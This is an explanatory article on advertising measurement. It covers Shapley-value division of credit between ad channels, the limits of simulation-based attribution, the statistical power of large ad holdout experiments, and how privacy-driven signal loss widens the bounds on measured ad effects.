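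Sums above 100 can arise even though the model is linear, because using one part can lead people to use another. Suppose channel 1 brings in 10 directly and another 20 by getting people to use channel 2, which brings in 30 without channel 1's help. Shutting down channel 1 loses 30, shutting down channel 2 loses 50, and shutting down both loses 60. The Shapley shares are 20 and 40, because each channel gets half of the 20 that needs both. Weitze's division also splits an indirect effect in half when it lets the second ad respond to the first.

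The simulation's accuracy depends on its regressions, which are estimated from observed behaviour. The model also assumes that when someone uses the surface and buys something in the same week, the use may have caused the purchase but never the reverse. Without these same-week effects, the surface's total value falls from 100 to 75.2.

Mukerji and colleagues expect the reverse to be rare. But the two most valuable groups of features help people buy products again or look up product information, and over 85 per cent of the value comes from cheap or regular purchases such as groceries and baby products. This fits their view that the surface makes shopping easier, though it fits equally well with customers reordering nappies they would have bought anyway.

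Their margins of error, typically 5 to 7 per cent, cover only chance variation in the sample. They have not yet compared the model's valuations with experiments.

### What experiments cannot supply

Even a very large experiment can miss an effect of ordinary size. The median Facebook experiment in the 2022 study had 7.4 million users. It withheld the ad from a tenth of them, and 77 per cent of the rest saw it. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of people buy without seeing the ad, and that seeing it raises this rate by 5 per cent, the median lift for late outcomes. The groups would then differ by about 1.5 purchases per 10,000 users, roughly twice the standard error, so the experiment would detect the effect only about half the time. In the study, 60 per cent of the results for late outcomes were statistically significant.

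Dividing credit requires measuring more than one campaign's effect. In a factorial experiment like the one Google's researchers described, with two ads, A and B, and four equal groups, the Shapley value can be measured more precisely than the quantities a manager needs. It averages two differences and so uses all four groups, which makes its standard error about 30 per cent smaller than that of a leave-one-out effect and half that of the interaction effect. A shop could therefore learn A's Shapley value fairly precisely and still not know whether A and B help or replace each other.

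Splitting 7.4 million users among the 1,024 combinations of ten ads leaves about 7,200 in each group. At a purchase rate of 0.4 per cent, about 29 people in each group would buy. Lewis and colleagues reject holding out half the audience of every ad because advertisers would miss many of the people they want to reach.

Steps that people choose to take are also hard to test by experiment. A shop can withhold an ad at random, but nobody in the group without the ad can click on it, so there is no matching group to compare with the people who clicked. Amazon therefore needs attribution models to assign credit to clicks.

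Results from randomised experiments arrive late and go out of date. When Gordon and colleagues predicted the effects of Meta campaigns from a year missing from the training data, the share of variation their predictions explained fell by 21 percentage points.

Privacy rules can remove information even from a well-run experiment. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) studies what happens when a platform cannot match some purchases to users, hides small groups or adds random noise to its reports. Suppose a report shows 54 purchases per 1,000 people with the ad and 45 without it, and the shop knows only that between 80 and 100 per cent of purchases in each group reach the report. The true effect could then be anywhere from a loss of about 2 purchases per 1,000 (54 − 45/0.8) to a gain of about 22 (54/0.8 − 45). Adding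 more users would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing records.

Shekhar and Howard applied simulated losses of this kind to two public experiments, one with two million advertising records and one with 64,000 customers, only some of whom were sent emails. Both show a positive effect in the complete data. After adding noise and accounting for sampling uncertainty, Shekhar and Howard couldn't confirm a positive effect in either experiment under any of the settings they tried. More detailed reports were less conclusive. When sampling error was ignored, the email data supported a positive effect in all of the broad customer groups, but in only 36 per cent of the very narrow ones.
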